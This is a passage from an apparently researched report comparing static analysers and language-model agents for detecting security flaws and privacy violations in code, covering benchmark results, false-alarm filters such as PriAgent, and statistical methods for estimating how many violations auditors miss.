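Every model was more precise than every analyser by the published averages. SonarQube and CodeQL had the highest precision when it was calculated from the totals, but they achieved this by reporting very little. GPT-4.1 missed 8 of the 63 flaws, while Snyk Code, the best analyser, missed 21.

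The test favours the models in two ways. The average project has about 4,200 characters, roughly two pages of text, so a model never has to search for the relevant code. The scoring also ignored the line numbers in the models' reports, because the models always named the right file but the wrong place in it. In some false alarms, the models reported that a library was out of date when the project already used the latest version. Analysers usually avoid this mistake by checking a list that their makers keep current.

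### Agents on larger programs

In September 2026, Tal, Liu and colleagues ran a much harder test, reported in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*. It succeeds Snyk's smaller JavaScript test but, unlike that one, doesn't use the findings of Snyk's own analyser as the answer key. It has 20 web applications of up to about 60,000 lines, with 108 flaws, 62 of which involve more than one file. The researchers wrote a working attack for each flaw to show that an outsider could exploit it. In most cases an auditor got credit only if it named the right type of flaw and pointed to within two lines of both the source and the sink.

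Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, here running its built-in security review, and Codex Security is OpenAI's security scanner.

| Auditor | Flaws found, of 108 | Reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 20.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 74.6% |
| Both lists of reports together | 101 | 539 | 18.7% |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 20.8% |

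The gap between Snyk Code and Claude Code is too small to mean anything on 108 flaws, but each found flaws that the other missed. Snyk Code found 16 that Claude Code missed, 13 of them within a single file. Claude Code found 12 that Snyk Code missed, 7 of which crossed files. Adding the reports of the five other auditors that Tal and colleagues scored in the same way would not have raised the total number of flaws found above 101.

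The test understates Snyk Code's precision. Of its 336 reports that matched no listed flaw, 87% concerned types of problem the test did not cover, including 195 passwords or keys written into the code, and many of these may be real. Counting only the types the test covered, its precision was 69%, against 81% for Claude Code. Codex Security lost most of its points for giving the wrong location. When run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it pointed to the right file for 80 flaws but to the right lines for only 34.

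Claude Code missed some flaws because of its instructions, not its model. In the built-in review, the model must ignore one type of flaw and report two others only when it is extremely confident. Tal and colleagues replaced those instructions with a plain audit prompt and ran the same model on 19 of the applications. It found 93 of 105 flaws, compared with 83 under the built-in review and 87 for Snyk Code. A company that buys a ready-made privacy auditor would likewise inherit its maker's decisions about what to report.

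The analyser, Snyk Code, scanned all 20 applications in 8 minutes, while the agents scored in the same way took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. Snyk Code also gave identical results when the researchers ran it twice more. They ran each agent only once per application, so the test doesn't show how much the agents' answers vary.

All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code. They used AI models to plant some of the flaws, including models from the same families they later tested, and a model may be better at detecting flaws written by itself or a related model. Some of the prompts contained examples from a Snyk database, which could help Snyk's analyser instead. Nobody recorded which flaws came from which prompt, so the size of either effect is unknown.

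Ordinary code produces many more false alarms than programs full of planted flaws. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven tools, including four traditional analysers and two general agents. The agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, had the highest recall on 265 known flaws. But of 6,442 warnings sampled from the tools' runs on 24 active open-source projects, 5,896 (92%) were false, and both kinds of tool produced them. The most common cause was misidentifying an important point in the program, such as treating something harmless as a sink.

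The share of flaws found depends heavily on which model is used. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had each introduced a security flaw into software such as Firefox. The share found ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. The test included no static analyser and did not measure false alarms.

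Weaker tools of either kind do much worse. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that the free version of Semgrep, a pattern-matching code analyser, found none of four known flaws in WordPress plugins, while a model-based method found three. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), agents built on general-purpose open-source models had recall of at most 25% and false-positive rates of 49% to 90%.

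### How far these results apply to privacy rules

Static analysers did best on flaws that follow a fixed pattern. In its test, Snyk Code found all 11 open redirects (links that an attacker can use to send visitors to another site) and all 16 flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Some privacy violations also follow a fixed pattern, such as sending an identifier to an unencrypted address or writing it to a log, so analysers will probably do well on those too.

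Three of the 108 flaws depended on which user was allowed to see or change which record. Snyk Code found none of them, and the Claude Code configurations found two or three. These flaws are the closest the security tests come to purpose limitation, which also depends on whether a particular use of a record is allowed. The results suggest that models have an advantage on such rules, but three cases are very little evidence.

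Both methods should be less accurate on privacy rules than on security flaws, for two reasons. First, the dangerous data in most security flaws comes from outside the program through a limited number of functions, but personal data may be in any variable, so the analyser starts from a less complete list of sources. Second, an SQL injection is a flaw whatever the company intended, while a flow of personal data may be lawful. The second difference matters much less when the rule is an internal policy that forbids a specific flow. No published test appears to compare an established analyser with a current model on the same set of labelled privacy violations.

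### Letting a model choose the sources and sinks

One way to combine the methods is to have the model write the analyser's lists of sources and sinks. IRIS, which Li, Dutta and Naik introduced in 2024, was an early example. The model labels the functions that a program calls as possible sources or sinks, CodeQL traces the data between them, and the model then reviews the paths CodeQL found. On 120 Java projects with known flaws, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of the flaws, while CodeQL with its usual lists found 27.

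Longer lists of sources and sinks also create more work. *CT0* (2026) applied the IRIS method to four Java projects and used a fast model to label the functions. The labelling took less time, but CodeQL then found substantially more paths for the larger model to review, and recall did not improve in the test. In *QLCoder* (2025), some IRIS queries contained so many sources and sinks that the computer ran out of memory.

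Several later systems have the model write more of the analysis. *ARQ* (2026) describes QLCoder, which writes a CodeQL query from a known flaw's description, and KNighter, which builds checkers from a project's history of changes. QLCoder's results include two types of flaw that resemble privacy violations. It wrote a successful query for all three cases in which sensitive information reached a log, but for none of the three cases in a broader category of exposed information.

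A model that writes queries freely can make more mistakes than one that fills in a form. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) gave models 20 questions about Java code, such as how a user's input reaches a database call. The models either wrote a query directly, filled in a form from which ordinary code built the query, or worked as agents with search tools. Qwen 2.5 72B got the right result 58% of the time with the form, 43% when it wrote the query itself, and 25% as an agent, although the agents used about eight times as much text. These were older, fairly small models, and newer ones may write better queries. Still, in a privacy audit, a lawyer could check a form entry such as "source: date of birth" without reading a query.

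### Letting a model sift the alarms

A model can instead work after the analyser, reading each alarm and dismissing those it classifies as false. This is attractive because reviewing alarms by hand is slow. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the advertising division of the Chinese technology company Tencent, where people review every alarm from the company's analyser once or twice, at about 10 minutes each. More than 90% of the alarms were false.

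The test used 433 alarms that Tencent's staff had already judged, 328 of them false and 105 real bugs. The bugs were ordinary programming errors, such as dividing by zero. When asked directly, the models did poorly. Claude Opus 4 kept 83% of the real bugs but removed only 26% of the false alarms. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the bug, then has a model work out whether those conditions can all hold. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model.

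LLM4PFA also dismissed real bugs, keeping 88% of them with Claude Opus 4 and 75% with GPT-4o. With Claude, a reviewer would read about 111 alarms instead of 433, saving some 54 hours at 10 minutes each, but the filter would have removed 13 of the 105 real bugs. Du and colleagues note that 88% is below the 90% that companies expect, and suggest that the filter could replace one round of human review but not all of it. The filter costs at most $0.12 per alarm. The models' explanations also cut the time people took to review an alarm from about 10 minutes to 3.

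*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter for CodeQL. For each alarm, the model receives the code along the reported path, notes on what each step does to the data, and a short checklist for that type of flaw. The test set was 58 alarms from seven open-source Java projects, of which 23 were real flaws and 35 were false alarms. The published recall of 91.4% for GPT-5 is the share of false alarms it removed (32 of 35), not the share of real flaws it kept, since no whole number out of 23 gives 91.4%. GPT-5 dismissed no real flaws, so it did better than that figure suggests. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, removed 33 false alarms, but its published precision implies that it also dismissed 5 of the real flaws.

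Sifting CodeQL's alarms cannot find flaws that CodeQL missed. Two of the seven projects each had a known flaw, but none of CodeQL's 29 alarms in those projects pointed to it. A perfect filter would have dismissed all 29 alarms and reported no flaws in either project.

Giving an agent the analyser's findings does not guarantee that it will use them. Tal and colleagues required Claude Code, running Opus 5 at medium effort, to scan each application with Snyk Code. Claude Code found 80 flaws with the scan and 81 without it, although Snyk Code alone had found 89. The 80 included none of the 16 flaws that Snyk Code had found and Claude Code had missed at higher effort. The agent was still following the built-in review instructions, which may have led it to discard some of Snyk's findings.

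A filter must also run again after each scan. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) examines whether changing CodeQL's queries can instead stop the same false alarms from recurring. One query, which looks for sensitive data reaching logs, produced 2,987 alarms that did not match a known flaw. The researchers read 500 false alarms from ten queries and wrote exceptions for the patterns they saw, such as code that runs only in tests. The exceptions removed 82% of those 500 but only 16% of all reports from the ten queries, because many patterns were specific to one project. The revised queries still reported seven of the eight real findings. Coding agents could adapt the exceptions to a new project in 56% to 62% of cases when given the researchers' versions, and in 28% without them.

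### How PriAgent checks each flow against the privacy policy

For privacy, a model can also judge whether the company has disclosed a real data flow. *PriAgent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents such a system for Android apps. Its example is a weather app and a calculator app that both send the phone's location over the network. FlowDroid reports the same flow for both, but only the weather app needs the location.

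PriAgent starts from an analyser's list of flows, each with its source, its sink and the chain of methods between them. It then works in four stages, and uses a model with a separate prompt for each task:

1. It groups similar flows to save money. If two flows have sources in the same code package and sinks in the same package, it treats them as one. It also shortens loops in the chain.
2. It picks out at most five methods per flow that are likely to decide the matter. It looks for methods that change the data, check for permission or consent, lie close to the source or sink, combine the data with other identifiers, or belong to a suspiciously specialised part of the code.
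3. It reads the code of those methods, summarising any that are longer than 3,000 tokens, together with the relevant Android documentation and three worked examples of common false alarms. It then judges whether the flow is a real leak, gives its reasons and states its confidence.
4. It extracts from the privacy policy what the company claims to collect, use and share, and compares the claims with each remaining flow. The flow is either declared, not clearly declared, or a high-risk violation, and the report includes a short explanation for a human analyst.

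The grouping could hide a violation. If an app sends the device ID to an advertiser from two places and only one checks for consent, the two flows might receive a single verdict.

The researchers first tested whether PriAgent could tell real flows from false ones in TaintBench, the collection of 39 malicious apps. They ran three analysers with and without it. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models they tried:

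| Analyser | Real flows found | False alarms | Real flows missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid alone | 70 | 25 | 116 | 73.7% | 37.6% |
| FlowDroid with PriAgent | 68 | 5 | 118 | 93.2% | 36.6% |
| Amandroid alone | 20 | 15 | 166 | 57.1% | 10.8% |
| Amandroid with PriAgent | 20 | 3 | 166 | 87.0% | 10.8% |
| AppShark alone | 85 | 18 | 101 | 82.5% | 45.7% |
| AppShark with PriAgent | 83 | 4 | 103 | 95.4% | 44.6% |

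PriAgent removed 20 of FlowDroid's 25 false alarms but also dismissed 2 of its 70 real flows. It could not recover the 116 flows that FlowDroid missed, because it only reads what the analyser reports. Better lists of sources and sinks would probably not have recovered them. For this test, Zhang and colleagues took the lists from TaintBench's answers, so FlowDroid already had the start and end points of every leak. It still missed 62% of the leaks, presumably because it failed to trace the data between those points.

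On 20 popular apps with no known malicious behaviour, PriAgent cut FlowDroid's 583 alarms to 245. Zhang and colleagues call the 338 dismissed alarms false positives, but they don't describe an independent check. Some of the dismissals are legal judgements. PriAgent treats a flow as harmless if it starts only after the user taps "Agree", but a tap doesn't show that the consent screen was clear. It also treats `getDeviceId()` as harmless because Android 10 restricts it, but that restriction doesn't cover older phones or an employer's device-management app.

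The largest test covered 300 randomly chosen apps from Google Play that had a privacy policy. The analyser raised 9,384 alarms, PriAgent classified 2,304 flows as real, and comparing these with the policies left 127 possible violations. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 119, in 54 apps, a precision of 93.7%. In 79 of the confirmed cases the policy did not mention the transmission, and in 40 it contradicted the code.

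PriAgent takes about 25 seconds and $0.16 per flow. If that price applies to every alarm, the 300-app audit cost about $1,500, or less than $13 for each confirmed violation. Most of the savings come from reading only part of the code. When the researchers removed the stage that selects up to five methods, the cost on a sample of 15 apps rose from $3.04 to $45.60, and accuracy fell.

The recall of the 300-app audit is unknown because the researchers checked only the 127 cases that PriAgent flagged, not the alarms it dismissed, the flows it classified as declared, or the 246 apps without a confirmed violation. The audit also tests only whether a company disclosed what its app does. A game could pass if its company discloses that the game sends device IDs to advertisers, even if it sends them when players refuse.

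### Adding reports and removing them

Sifting and policy checks make an analyser's report shorter and more accurate, but they cannot add violations that the analyser missed, and it can miss many. In a test of code written by a DeepSeek model, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of the applications that an attacker could exploit. A model that relied on those flags would have had nothing to fix in the other two thirds, and might have treated that code as safe.

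The model can raise recall in two ways. In IRIS, it gives the analyser new places to look, which helps when the analyser's lists are incomplete. An independent audit by the model can also find flows that the analyser loses track of for other reasons, such as when data passes through a third-party library or from a server to a web page. Tal and colleagues found seven real flaws of this kind that were neither on their list of flaws nor in Snyk Code's reports. Combining the two independent audits raised the number of listed flaws found from 89 to 101.

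The combined list then has 539 reports, so a company might want a model to filter those as well. If the filter kept 88% of the real findings, as the best one did at Tencent, about 89 of the 101 flaws would remain, the same number that Snyk Code found alone. Reviewers would have far fewer false alarms to read, but the gain in recall would be lost. To keep that gain, the company could use the filter to rank the reports for review without deleting any.

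## How many violations go unnoticed, and how can that be measured?

A company learns about an auditor's false alarms when its engineers investigate them. It usually learns about a missed violation only when a user complains, a regulator investigates or a developer happens upon the code, because hardly anyone rereads code that has just passed an audit. The company also can't calculate the auditor's recall, because that requires the total number of violations, including the ones nobody has found.

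### A hundred violations in 10,000 changes

Suppose a company's developers make 10,000 changes to its code, and 1% of them break a privacy rule. The auditor has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful changes:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Lawful changes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 reports are real, or about one in seven. The auditor correctly clears 95% of lawful changes, but lawful changes outnumber violations 99 to 1, so the remaining 5% produce 495 false alarms. If 10% of the changes broke a rule, the same auditor would make 1,250 reports, and 800 of them would be real. Precision measured on a test set with many violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary code.

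The 20 misses are among 9,425 passed changes, about one in 470. Tencent's staff needed ten minutes to review an alarm. At that rate, reading the 575 reports would take about 96 hours, and reading everything that passed would take about 1,570 hours.

Overall accuracy can also hide misses. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a classifier that decides which of the company's data needs protection. One version labelled almost everything non-sensitive and had high overall accuracy but low recall on a rare sensitive category. Meta now measures recall separately for each category.

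### What happens when a company cuts false alarms

Suppose the engineers complain about the 495 false alarms, and the company sets the auditor to report only the cases it is most confident about. The share of lawful changes it flags falls from 5% to 1%, and its recall falls from 80% to 60%:

| Setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
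| Stricter | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |

The company can easily see that there are fewer reports, that more of them are real, and that the engineers are happier. The number of missed violations has doubled, but no one has measured it.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that faced this trade-off. The system writes tests for a proposed code change and looks for any that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Most such failures come from changes the developer intended, so language models and hand-written rules score each failure. Discarding the lowest-scoring ones cut human review work by about 70%. When the models called a failure a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time. But Becker and colleagues point out that almost all the failures were false alarms, so a filter that discarded everything would also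 have scored well. Based on their experience of reading failures by hand, they believe their filter discarded no real bugs.

Meta also found a way to reduce the time engineers spend on false alarms. It asked them a short question, such as whether they expected a certain value to change from true to false, instead of asking them to debug a test. Of 41 such messages, only 8 concerned real bugs, but engineers needed no more than a few minutes to dismiss the others. Four of the 8 bugs would have caused serious failures. If engineers can dismiss false alarms that quickly, a company has less reason to give up recall to avoid them.

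### Auditors in a chain

Many audits run in stages, and a violation has to survive all of them to reach the final report. The recall of the whole chain is the product of the stages' recalls. Suppose an audit starts with 100 violations:

| Stage | Recall of the stage | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the personal data | 90% | 90 |
| Trace where the data goes | 80% | 72 |
| Filter out likely false alarms | 90% | 65 |
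| Human review | 95% | 62 |

No stage looks especially bad, but the audit misses 38 of the 100 violations. Perfect filtering and human review would raise the number found only from 62 to 72, because they cannot recover violations that earlier steps missed. PriAgent likewise could not make up for the flows that its static analysers had missed.

Multiplying the stages' recall rates gives the exact overall recall only if the company measures each stage on the violations that reach it. Suppose it tests the tracing stage and the filter separately on the same 100 violations, and each loses 20. Multiplying 80% by 80% gives an overall recall of 64%. But if both stages lose the same 20 difficult cases, the other 80 pass through both, and the real figure is 80%.

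### Two auditors side by side

Two auditors that each examine all the code can catch each other's misses. If their recalls are r1 and r2, and their errors are independent, the share of violations that both miss is:

```
(1 - r1) × (1 - r2)
```

If two auditors with recalls of 80% and 70% make independent errors, both will miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of violations. If the second auditor misses every violation that the first one misses, the pair still misses 20%. Shared errors do no harm in a chain, where every step must catch the violation, but they remove the benefit of a second, separate audit.

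In a security test by Tal and colleagues where the flaws were already known, Snyk Code missed 19 of 108 and Claude Code missed 23. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about four of the same flaws, but they missed seven. Each still found most of the flaws the other missed.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two language models probably miss more of the same violations than a model and a static analyser do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. As models improve, adding a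 second one from another company may therefore provide less protection.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each pair whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

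```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × c)
```

The average correlation between the models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.39, a panel of nine models is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, adding more models can't raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right almost always.

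People also disagreed about many of Kohli's sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But models' errors overlap similarly on other tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which had models check product labels for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

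None of these three studies concerns code, where the evidence is thinner and more mixed. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models as code reviewers, and in 19 of 150 samples none of them found anything. The study concludes that a second model adds false alarms without finding many more bugs. But its published table shows recall falling when two models' findings are combined, which is impossible because the combined list includes everything the first model found. If the table's precision and recall columns were accidentally swapped, adding a second model raised recall from 49% to between 63% and 69%. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each model caught some flaws the others missed.

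Shared errors also make it risky to have one model grade another. Kim, Garg and their co-authors found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A company that used a language model to check its auditor's clean reports would probably overestimate the auditor's recall for the same reason.

### Planting known violations

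One way to estimate recall is to put violations into the code on purpose and count how many the auditor reports. If it reports 80 of 100, its recall on violations of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Writing realistic violations by hand is slow, but a language model can produce them in bulk.

Meta has done this on a large scale, although its aim was to write better tests. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a tool called ACH, short for Automated Compliance Hardener. An engineer gives it an example of an earlier privacy bug, and it then works in four steps:

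1. A model rewrites a class (a unit of code) so that its methods contain typical bugs that would cause a similar privacy violation.
2. ACH keeps the faulty version only if it still builds and passes all the existing tests, which means that those tests would not have caught the fault.
3. The model judges whether the faulty version really behaves differently from the original.
4. The model writes a new test that passes on the original and fails on the faulty version.

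Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) gives the example of a planted fault that shares messages with people who should not see them. If a developer later makes the same mistake, the new test for that fault should catch it.

Between late October and the end of December 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes from products including WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. It produced 9,095 faulty versions that built and passed the existing tests, and the model classified 4,660 of them as behaving differently from the original. ACH then wrote 571 tests, which the researchers estimate caught about 15% of the faulty versions that truly behaved differently. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed for usefulness, but of the tests they rated for relevance, they judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely about privacy.

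Meta's experience suggests that a company measuring an auditor this way must check that the planted faults are real. When Foster and colleagues examined 381 faulty versions by hand, 36% behaved exactly like the original. In many of these, the model had only added a comment announcing a bug, such as one that skips the check for inactivated users. If 36 of 100 planted violations were empty, an auditor with a true recall of 80% would appear to have a recall of about 51%.

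Second, the company must remove any signs that a fault is planted. ACH marks the beginning and end of each fault with comments, which would show an auditor where to look.

Third, the planted violations must resemble the ones developers really make. Becker and colleagues rely on decades of research suggesting that tests which catch artificial faults also tend to catch real ones, but that research doesn't show that an auditor's recall is the same on both. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that language models could often repair real, publicly known flaws but mostly failed on artificial variants. An auditor might also do much better on one kind than the other. If a language model plants the violations, an auditor that uses a similar model could score well on them and still miss the violations that people write. *The Specification as Quality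 Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by a model focused on the mistakes models make and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers.

### Checking a random sample of passed code

A company can also choose some of the changes that passed the audit at random and have experts read them closely. Suppose a share *p* of the passed changes are violations. The chance that *n* randomly chosen changes contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a sample with no violations:

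```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3/n
```

If experts read 300 passed changes and find no violations, the company can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the passed changes are violations. In the example, 1% of the 9,425 passed changes would still be 94 missed violations. The auditor caught 80, so its recall could be as low as 46%.

To show that recall is at least 80%, the experts would need to read about 1,400 passed changes without finding a violation. If there were 20 misses, though, a sample of that size would contain three on average. The company would correctly estimate 20 misses from those three, but the 95% range would run from about 4 to 58, which means a recall between 58% and 95%. Reading the sample would take about 235 hours at ten minutes per change.

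Experts can read fewer changes overall if they read more of those likely to contain violations. Suppose 500 of the passed changes touch personal data and contain 15 of the 20 misses. Experts who read 250 of those 500 and 50 of the other 8,925 would expect to find seven or eight misses, while 300 changes chosen at random from the whole set would contain fewer than one on average. Each miss found in the first group counts as two, because the experts read half of the group. The drawback is that reading only 50 of the remaining 8,925 changes gives little information about that group, where up to 6% could still be violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) applies a similar approach to online content, using machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it.

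The method assumes that the experts recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, a sample of size n with no reported violations rules out rates above 6/n rather than 3/n. Experts who see only the code will also overlook violations that depend on facts outside it. A model can't simply replace the experts. At Meta, changes to a classifier seemed to improve it when the team scored it against the same model's earlier labels, but testing it against a fixed set of labels reviewed by people showed that it had drifted from the policy.

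### Comparing two auditors' findings

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two auditors. Suppose one finds 40 real violations, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second auditor found 20 of the first one's 40, so its recall is about 50%. Since it found 30, there should be about 60 violations in all:

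```
40 × 30 / 20 = 60
```

Together the auditors found 50 different violations out of an estimated 60, so about 10 remain undiscovered. This method takes little work, because the company only has to confirm the reported violations and match the two lists. But it assumes that the auditors' errors are independent. Suppose there are another 40 violations that neither auditor can detect, perhaps because they depend on a contract that neither has seen. The lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60, although the true number would be 100.

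The security test by Tal and colleagues can be used to check the method. Snyk Code found 89 flaws and Claude Code found 85, with 73 in common. This gives an estimate of about 104 flaws, close to the true total of 108. But the estimate implies that the two auditors together missed two or three flaws, when they actually missed seven. Two language models with strongly correlated errors would probably produce a worse underestimate, so it is best to compare auditors that work very differently and to treat the result as a minimum.

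### Comparing the audit with the running program

The last method is to run the program, record what it does with personal data, and check whether the auditor reported it. Suppose testers use an app for an hour, record its network traffic, and find that it sends identifiers to advertisers without consent in 12 different ways. If the auditor reported 9 of them, its recall on these violations is 75%. Samhi and colleagues tested static analysers' call graphs in a similar way.

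This method's main assumption is that the test run reaches the code containing the violations. Zhang and colleagues, who built PriAgent, note that tools that monitor running apps can miss violations because automated testing reaches only part of the code. A leak that happens only after a rare error, or only for users in one country, may never occur during the test. The app's network traffic also won't show what the company later does with the data on its servers. If the static analyser also tends to miss violations on unusual paths, the test will leave out the violations the analyser is worst at finding, and the estimated recall will be too high. The method also needs a person to decide whether each recorded transmission was lawful.

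All four methods are harder to trust if a developer has deliberately hidden a violation.

### The violations that auditors miss most

Auditors are especially likely to miss a safeguard that should exist but doesn't. Suppose an app stores users' location history and never deletes it, even after they close their accounts. This probably breaches the GDPR's limit on how long a company may keep personal data, but no line of code is wrong, and a taint analyser has no suspicious flow to report. A model has to recognise that the app needs deletion code and confirm that the project contains none. Rule-based analysers also have trouble with wording. The one that Ran and colleagues wrote did not detect misleading text on a consent screen.

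Testers can close an account and check whether its data disappear, if they think of this problem. Planting violations can also help, because a model can create one by removing an existing safeguard, such as a consent check. Meta's researchers examined faulty versions by hand and found that 28% of them only removed code. But deletion doesn't work on a program whose developers never wrote the safeguard.

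Violations that involve several files are also easy to miss, since each file may look harmless on its own. The GDPR benchmark can't measure how often this happens, because Ran and colleagues assumed that everything relevant to a violation was in one file. They acknowledge that this could put all the methods they tested at a disadvantage when a violation crosses files. The security test suggests that an agent that searches the whole project may miss fewer of these violations.

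Recall is hardest to measure for rare kinds of violation. The GDPR benchmark has only one violation of Article 16 and one of Article 18, which covers restricting the use of data, so an auditor's measured recall on either article can only be 0% or 100%. To estimate a recall of 80% to within ten percentage points, a test needs about 60 examples of that kind of violation. The highest recall any method achieved on the benchmark, averaged over the articles, was 6.5%, but the problems with the benchmark's scoring make that figure unreliable.

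A random sample of a company's code will seldom contain enough rare violations to measure how many go unnoticed. When Meta builds a test set for a new classifier, it deliberately includes rare sensitive categories, borderline cases and harmless data that looks sensitive. It once tried a broad rule that let the system classify more data automatically but lowered recall on one sensitive category. Meta was tracking recall for that category, so it noticed the drop during a trial and narrowed the rule before using it. When a miss would have serious consequences, Meta also sends data that probably belongs to a rare sensitive category to a person, even if the model is moderately confident in its answer.

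## Can code hide a violation from an auditor?

Code that defeats an auditor usually does so by accident. Some developers write confusing code, some companies scramble their apps so that competitors cannot copy them, and a few people want a violation to pass. The code can look equally hard to read in all three cases, but what the auditor can see differs.

### Who has a reason to hide something

A developer who writes unclear code has no motive to mislead anyone, and the auditor usually has the whole repository and its history. A column called `c1` that holds IP addresses can still cause the auditor to miss a violation, but the developer can quickly explain the column if asked.

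Vendors have a commercial reason to make their apps hard to read, because rivals can copy an app or repackage it under another name. They ship compiled code, which a computer has translated from the original source, and often obfuscate it as well, making it harder to understand without changing what it does. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) examined more than 500,000 Android apps from 2016 to 2023 and estimates that developers had obfuscated over 90% of the top 1,000. ProGuard, a common obfuscation tool, comes free with Google's own programming environment. Obfuscation is therefore poor evidence of a violation, and an auditor that treated it as suspicious would flag nearly every popular app.

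The vendor's own auditors can read the original source, but regulators, app stores and outside researchers usually have only the shipped app. A company that builds an advertiser's compiled library into its own product has the same problem with that library.

An employee might hide a violation to get around an internal policy, or a company might hide one to mislead a regulator. The employee can choose the names and comments that the company's auditor will read, but usually cannot change the auditor. The company has more control because it also decides which source code and documents to give the regulator.

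### Names and comments as evidence

Suppose a game used to send its version number to an advertiser. A developer changes it to send the device ID but leaves the old name and comment in place:

```
// Sends the app version only
String version = telephonyManager.getDeviceId();
network.send("https://ads.example.com", version);
```

A taint analyser ignores the comment and the meaning of the name `version`, so it reports a leak here, as it would if the variable were called `a`. When it loses track of the data, for example through reflection, accurate names don't help it. Some static systems do rely on names, as Bing's labelling system, Grok, did.

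A language model reads the name and the comment as well as the code. Most current models would probably notice this mistake, because the call that fetches the ID is right below the comment. But if another file fetched the ID and the model saw only the last line, the name `version` would be its best evidence of what the game sends.

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading names affect models' understanding of code. They gave models a function and two descriptions, one correct and one of an unrelated function, and asked which one fitted. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time, and still did so when placeholders such as `var0` replaced the names. When the names came from the unrelated function, its accuracy fell to 76%.

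The effect of misleading names mostly disappeared when the surrounding code determined the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the types of 317 variables in such code, such as a number or a list. Misleading names caused no significant loss of accuracy. The models in both tests date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

Smaller models show a similar pattern. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked seven small open models to predict the output of short functions. The best model was right 64% of the time with either the original names or meaningless ones, and 52% of the time with misleading ones. In an earlier experiment, 50 students did the same tasks, and the most experienced did no worse with misleading names. The evidence on meaningless names is mixed, since *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that removing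 names made models worse at predicting output.

### How much a built app reveals

Renaming code does not hide everything from an auditor. Obfuscators rename a company's own classes and methods but normally keep the names of calls to Android and other outside libraries. A call to `getDeviceId()` therefore remains visible, even if the method that passes on its result is renamed `a`.

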